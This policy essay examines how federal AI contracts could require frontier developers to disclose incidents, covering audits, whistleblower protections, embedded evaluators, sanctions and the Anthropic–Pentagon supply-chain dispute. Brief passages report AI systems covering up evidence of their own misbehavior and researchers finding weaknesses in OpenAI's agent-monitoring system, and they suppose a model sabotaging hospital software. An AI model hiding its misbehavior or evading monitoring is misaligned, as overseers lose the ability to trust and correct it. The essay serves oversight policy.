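> (h) *Audit.* The agency, or an auditor it chooses, may inspect the Developer's monitoring alerts, incident records and test logs for any model these duties cover. The Developer shall keep these records for three years in a system that its models cannot alter.

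An auditor could compare a sample of serious alerts with the reports the developer filed, but a small random sample would often miss omissions. Suppose a developer had 1,000 serious alerts and hid five that it should have reported. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the five only about 41% of the time. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 450. Auditors should therefore concentrate on where omissions are most likely, such as tests that staff stopped early or alerts that they closed without an explanation.

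The logs themselves may be wrong. In October the nonprofit evaluator METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of their misbehavior. It also reported that month that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents after attacking it for three weeks. If monitoring misses an incident, a developer can honestly fail to report it, so an audit should test the monitoring as well as the paperwork.

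An agency can run its own tests on a model it has bought. If its testers quickly get the model to do something the developer reported it could not do, the developer's testing was probably poor, but this doesn't prove that the developer lied. The agency also cannot run these tests on an unreleased model.

Victims are another source of evidence. Once CIRCIA takes effect, a company that suffers a break-in may report that the attack came from an AI developer's servers. CISA could then check whether the developer had filed a matching report.

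### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees are more likely than auditors to know what a developer left out. A federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, prohibits contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who report gross mismanagement or waste, violations of law related to a federal contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, protects the same kinds of reports by employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors.

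The employee must tell a listed recipient, such as Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the agency's contract officials, law enforcement, or a manager or colleague responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency can order the company to rehire the employee and pay lost wages. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. An employment contract cannot waive these rights. Neither law offers a reward like the one a relator can receive.

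These laws would protect an engineer who told an inspector general that a model was sabotaging a hospital's software. They are less reliable for many AI safety concerns:

- A finding that a model *might* help someone make a pathogen may not be "specific" enough.
- Hiding an incident may break the contract without violating a law or regulation. This gap is smaller if the disclosure clause is itself part of the acquisition regulations.
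- A developer that sells through a reseller may argue that it is not a subcontractor, and a company with an other transaction agreement may argue that it is not a contractor.
- The laws do not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, an outside researcher or the company that the model attacked.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, but it may not cover other employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who report security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Like the other pending bills, it will expire in January if Congress does not pass it.

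A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate to report a hidden incident, whichever side is right. The company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports their warning that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues.

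A drafter cannot change the statutes, but the contract can require the developer not to retaliate against anyone who, in good faith, tells the government about an event the clause covers. It can also state that no confidentiality agreement prevents such a report. A standard FAR clause already prohibits agreements that stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, but an AI danger may not count as any of these.

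### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators' job would include reporting incidents, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. The companies also signed a White House accord that month pledging to work with independent evaluators, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

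On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

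OpenAI followed on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot is unpaid and lasts six weeks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator and company | What the company may have removed | Other limits on publishing |
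|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Cannot use what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

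All three evaluators may tell readers how these limits affected their work. This right is valuable because readers who know that something is missing can ask for it.

The limits of OpenAI's program would matter most for detecting omissions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows about a hidden incident would be unwise to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the evaluators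 are well chosen but their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to tell the public much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

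The same work shows what a buyer could gain from seeing the private version of a developer's report. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the judgment was.

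Critics question whether evaluators can be independent of companies that can withdraw their access. Gyges argues that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had affected how it designed the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer choose their own.

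A federal contract could fix some of this without a new institution. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its terms do not provide for a copy to any federal customer. An agency could require the developer to send it the same unredacted findings. It could also require the developer to let evaluators tell the government directly about any event the developer should have reported, and to notify the agency within a few days of cutting an evaluator's access. Developers would reasonably object that more copies increase the risk of leaks, so the agency should limit the findings to a few cleared readers.

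## Judging whether developers would accept the terms and obey them

Whether a developer signs a disclosure clause depends partly on which side needs the sale more. Developers have some leverage, because federal customers supply very little of a frontier developer's revenue and agencies would struggle to replace some models quickly. But a dispute with the government can cost a developer far more than the lost sales.

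### How much revenue is at stake

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic says its 2025 Pentagon award was a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have supplied about 0.3% of that $68 billion.

| Assumption | Amount in one year | Share of $68 billion |
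|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon spends the whole ceiling in one year | $200 million | 0.29% |
| The Pentagon spends the ceiling evenly over two years | $100 million | 0.15% |
| The Pentagon spends what it had actually committed to OpenAI by March 2026 | About $2 million | 0.003% |
| Anthropic supplies all 3.5 million federal employees at $20 a month each | $840 million | 1.2% |

The last row is a deliberately high estimate, since agencies are unlikely to buy from only one developer and OneGov prices have been far lower. The shares would be larger for a developer with less revenue. Even so, a threat to stop buying chatbots would not worry Anthropic much if it had only the lost sales to consider.

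### What else a developer could lose

Federal approval helps a developer win other customers. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That might reassure a bank choosing an AI vendor. Losing the government's approval can drive customers away. After the Trump administration banned Claude in February 2026, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that companies had put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

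A developer that does classified work gains experience that its competitors can't easily get. Before the ban, Claude was the only AI model that the military had approved for its classified networks, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*.

Losing federal business can also damage a developer's relationships with integrators and cloud companies. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Amazon and Google supply computing to both Anthropic and the Pentagon, so an order that made military suppliers choose between those two customers could threaten Anthropic's access to the computers that run Claude.

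Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was seeking an injunction, but the government did not rebut the figure.

Anthropic's business grew. Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and the number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, according to Quartz. This suggests that a developer can win some customers by resisting the Pentagon. It doesn't show that a federal ban is harmless, because a court suspended most of the restrictions within a month.

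The government also has powers unrelated to purchasing. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could happen again. A developer deciding whether to reject a disclosure clause would probably consider these powers too.

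### How much agencies depend on a few vendors

Agencies get most of their frontier models from four developers, and the ban on Claude was an unplanned test of how easily they can do without one of the four. Some agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of the ban, and the Treasury Department had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

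Removing Claude from larger systems took longer. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used the model. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but by September it had moved only about 90% of its classified work off them. Cloud companies and the department must test each replacement model before operational use. Staff then have to rewrite prompts and check that the new model does the same job properly.

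Trade associations told the court that the ban had frozen contractors' partnerships and left their "workflows thrown into disarray". Some contractors had to redesign what they sold the government because they had built Claude into it.

The government wanted Anthropic's newest model even while it was trying to remove Claude. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude, which would have meant declaring the model essential to national security. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

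So a developer with a clearly better model has bargaining power even over a government that has publicly banned it, at least until a competitor catches up. Agencies could improve their position by keeping a second model tested and ready. They would pay for some duplicate work, but could then insist on a disclosure clause without risking a shutdown.

### Sanctions from mild to severe

An agency whose vendor has signed the clause and broken it has several options.

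| Sanction | When the government can use it | Effect on the developer | Drawback for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended use | At any time under the GSA clause | Loses usage fees | Staff lose the tool |
| Withheld payment | While a report is overdue, if the contract says so | Waits for its money | Useless if the agency pays almost nothing |
| Poor performance rating | At the contract's regular review | Finds it harder to win later contracts | Takes effect slowly |
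| Termination for cause | After a serious breach | Loses the order and may owe some of the agency's costs | Agency must find a replacement |
| Suspension from contracting | On adequate evidence of serious misconduct, during an investigation | Cannot win new contracts from any agency | Every agency loses a supplier |
| Debarment | After a conviction or civil judgment, or if the evidence makes misconduct more likely than not | Cannot win new contracts, usually for up to three years | Every agency loses a supplier for longer |

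For a late report, the milder sanctions would probably be more useful than ending the contract. An agency can withhold a month's payment within days, and the developer can get it back by filing the report. The developer would know that few officials would end an important contract because a report arrived a week late.

To debar a company, an official at one agency sends it a notice, which normally stops the company from receiving new contracts from any agency. The company has 30 days to respond. Debarment is supposed to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a developer that fired the people who hid an incident and improved its controls could argue that debarment was no longer necessary.

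Debarment also has large exceptions. Existing contracts can continue, and an agency head can approve new ones for a compelling reason. Under the traditional FAR text, contractors may still buy commercially available off-the-shelf products from a debarred company. A debarred developer might therefore keep selling its ordinary commercial model through a reseller.

Large suppliers seldom face a full debarment, because it would also hurt the agencies that need them. They also have the resources to negotiate a compliance agreement instead. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space units whose employees had obtained a competitor's documents. The suspension lasted about 20 months, but the Air Force made exceptions, and the rest of Boeing kept selling to the government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP for more than a year, then lifted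 the suspension under an agreement. The agency suspended IBM in 2008 for only about a week.

Three cases are too few to show how often large companies escape, but they fit the idea that a company is harder to exclude when the government can't easily replace it. The government could buy fuel from other oil companies and launches from Lockheed Martin. Replacing IBM across the government would have been much harder, and replacing a leading AI model would be too. A threat to debar a frontier developer is therefore believable only if agencies have an alternative ready.

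The government did not use debarment against Anthropic. It chose a faster power that Congress had designed for threats to the supply chain.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser terms than the public gets. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

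In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

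At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. On February 27, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

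Hegseth relied on two laws. One, known as section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the restrictions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon had justified the restrictions mainly with a four-page memo in which its technology chief, Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust the company. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to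 a deal.

Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The government eventually argued that the company might tamper with a future version. She pointed out that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas military operation.

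Lin had considered the same events less significant. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

| Issue | California court, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
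|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterward were enough |

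The two courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. A court can more easily find that an American vendor is "any person" than that it is "an adversary". But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the difference in wording doesn't explain.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the second law at hidden, hostile sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, quotes her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argues that the ruling could be used to coerce vendors.

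On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon's exclusion stands under the second law, though Lin has ruled against the president's government-wide order and the designation under section 3252.

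The exclusion may affect more companies than it legally covers. The Justice Department conceded that the section 3252 designation did not bar defense contractors from using Claude for other work, or even from using it under a general license to write software for the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the September ruling, however, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

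### Whether the dispute makes disclosure more or less likely

The dispute can be read as evidence that purchasing power works. Anthropic dropped most of its limits because a customer asked, and refused to drop only two, which it considered central to its purpose. A duty to report incidents is much less likely to conflict with a company's principles. Developers have already voluntarily disclosed serious incidents and given outside evaluators access.

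Anthropic and Google have both announced new terms with GSA since its AI clause took effect, which also supports this reading. The evidence is only modest, because the clause requires so little about safety.

The other reading is that honest reporting becomes more dangerous when the government can punish a vendor this severely. Amodei defended the two limits by telling the Pentagon that they reflected Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He was telling a customer where his product might fail, which is close to what a disclosure clause requires. The Pentagon then built a case against the company partly from its public statements and one executive's question. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry about how officials would use a detailed incident report.

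Paragraph (c)(3) of the sample wording would require a developer to report when it strengthens a model's safeguards because of a dangerous test result. But in the September ruling, the appeals court counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of a supply-chain risk and held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. A developer that reported a new restriction could therefore be giving the Pentagon evidence for excluding it.

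So far, though, developers have kept reporting. After the ban, Anthropic told the government about the intrusion into its business systems and the weaknesses its models found in cryptography. GSA still signed new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after their models' break-ins, and no developer is known to have lost federal business for reporting an incident.

The first reading is therefore more useful for predicting whether developers would sign, and the second is more useful for predicting what they would write in a doubtful case. A developer would probably report an obvious break-in, since the victim might reveal it anyway, but would be more tempted to describe an ambiguous test result as harmless.

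A drafter could reduce that temptation by adding a sentence to paragraph (g), on how agencies may use reports:

> The agency will not treat the Developer or its models as a supply-chain risk on the grounds that the Developer filed a report or strengthened a safeguard described in one.

A contracting officer could not bind a cabinet secretary or the president to this promise. At the Pentagon, the secretary of defense would have to approve it, and a later secretary might look for a way around it. Only Congress could make the protection reliable, by amending the supply-chain laws.

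### Who might refuse, avoid the clause or report very little

Developers would probably negotiate the details of duties to report break-ins, stolen weights and serious harm, but then accept them. California already requires them to file some similar reports. They would resist required tests, audits of their research logs and reports about unreleased models, which cost more and could reveal commercial secrets.

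A developer is most likely to refuse outright if it earns little from the government or has a model that agencies badly need. If only one developer refused, an agency could buy from another, as the Pentagon did in the dispute over Claude. If all four refused the same paragraph, the agency would probably have to drop it. GSA should therefore negotiate the duties to report breaches and incidents first, so that a fight over required tests doesn't delay them.

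A less confrontational developer could sell only through resellers and cloud marketplaces and leave them to sign the clause. GSA could prevent this by requiring a direct agreement with the developer, but only if it was willing to remove a popular model from its list.

The most likely problem is that a developer will sign and then report as little as it can. Its quarterly report might list dozens of tests, describe each result as "within expected parameters" and give no numbers. An agency would have difficulty calling that concealment. The contract should require scores, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place for each test, and the agency should reject a report that omits them. The agency will need someone who can recognize an uninformative report.

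Small vendors, by contrast, might be willing to comply but unable to. Suppose a 20-person company sells a benefits-screening tool built on Gemini. It has no safety researchers and can't make Google change its standard terms. If the clause held it responsible for Google's reports, the company might have to leave the federal market, and larger integrators would gain its business.

The clause should therefore put the duties about laboratory tests, model weights and unreleased models only on companies that train frontier models. California's $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties is one possible dividing line. The small vendor would still report problems it saw in its own product, such as the tool wrongly deleting applications, and pass on any warning it received from Google.

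### The case for regulating developers directly

Many people who want more disclosure would say purchasing is the wrong tool. A contract covers only developers that choose to sell to the government, and the danger from a model has little to do with who buys it. A company that kept its most capable model for internal use could avoid every contractual duty by giving up federal sales worth less than 1% of its revenue. A law could cover the company whether or not it sold anything.

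Agencies also make poor regulators of the developers they buy from, because an agency that wants a discount or needs a model for an urgent project has a reason to overlook a late report. The Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions on Claude, so it may not be the best judge of whether a developer is being careful enough. A regulator that doesn't buy from developers would have less of a conflict of interest.

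Regulation can also treat developers more fairly. Congress can debate the duties in public, set fixed penalties and give companies a right to appeal before they pay. Hegseth's threats and the two conflicting rulings show how much a vendor can depend on one official's judgment when the government uses purchasing to pressure companies. Fixed fines could also be large enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size, whereas False Claims Act settlements over cybersecurity have been tiny compared with its revenue.

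These arguments are strong, and they are probably right about findings on unreleased models with no connection to an agency's work. The government's legal authority to demand findings through a contract is also weakest for findings of this kind.

Congress has not passed a federal reporting law, and agencies are using these models now. A hospital that relies on Gemini needs to hear about a dangerous fault whether or not Google has told a regulator. A contract can require the vendor to warn the hospital and help fix the problem, which a general reporting law might not do.

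Contracts can also help Congress write a better law. Transportation Command's badly drafted reporting clause led to an inquiry and then to a statute on critical contractors. If agencies tried several definitions of a dangerous capability finding, they would learn which ones developers could apply and which produced useless reports. Congress could use these lessons only if agencies shared them, so GSA should publish the clauses it tries, the number of reports each one produces and the changes vendors request.
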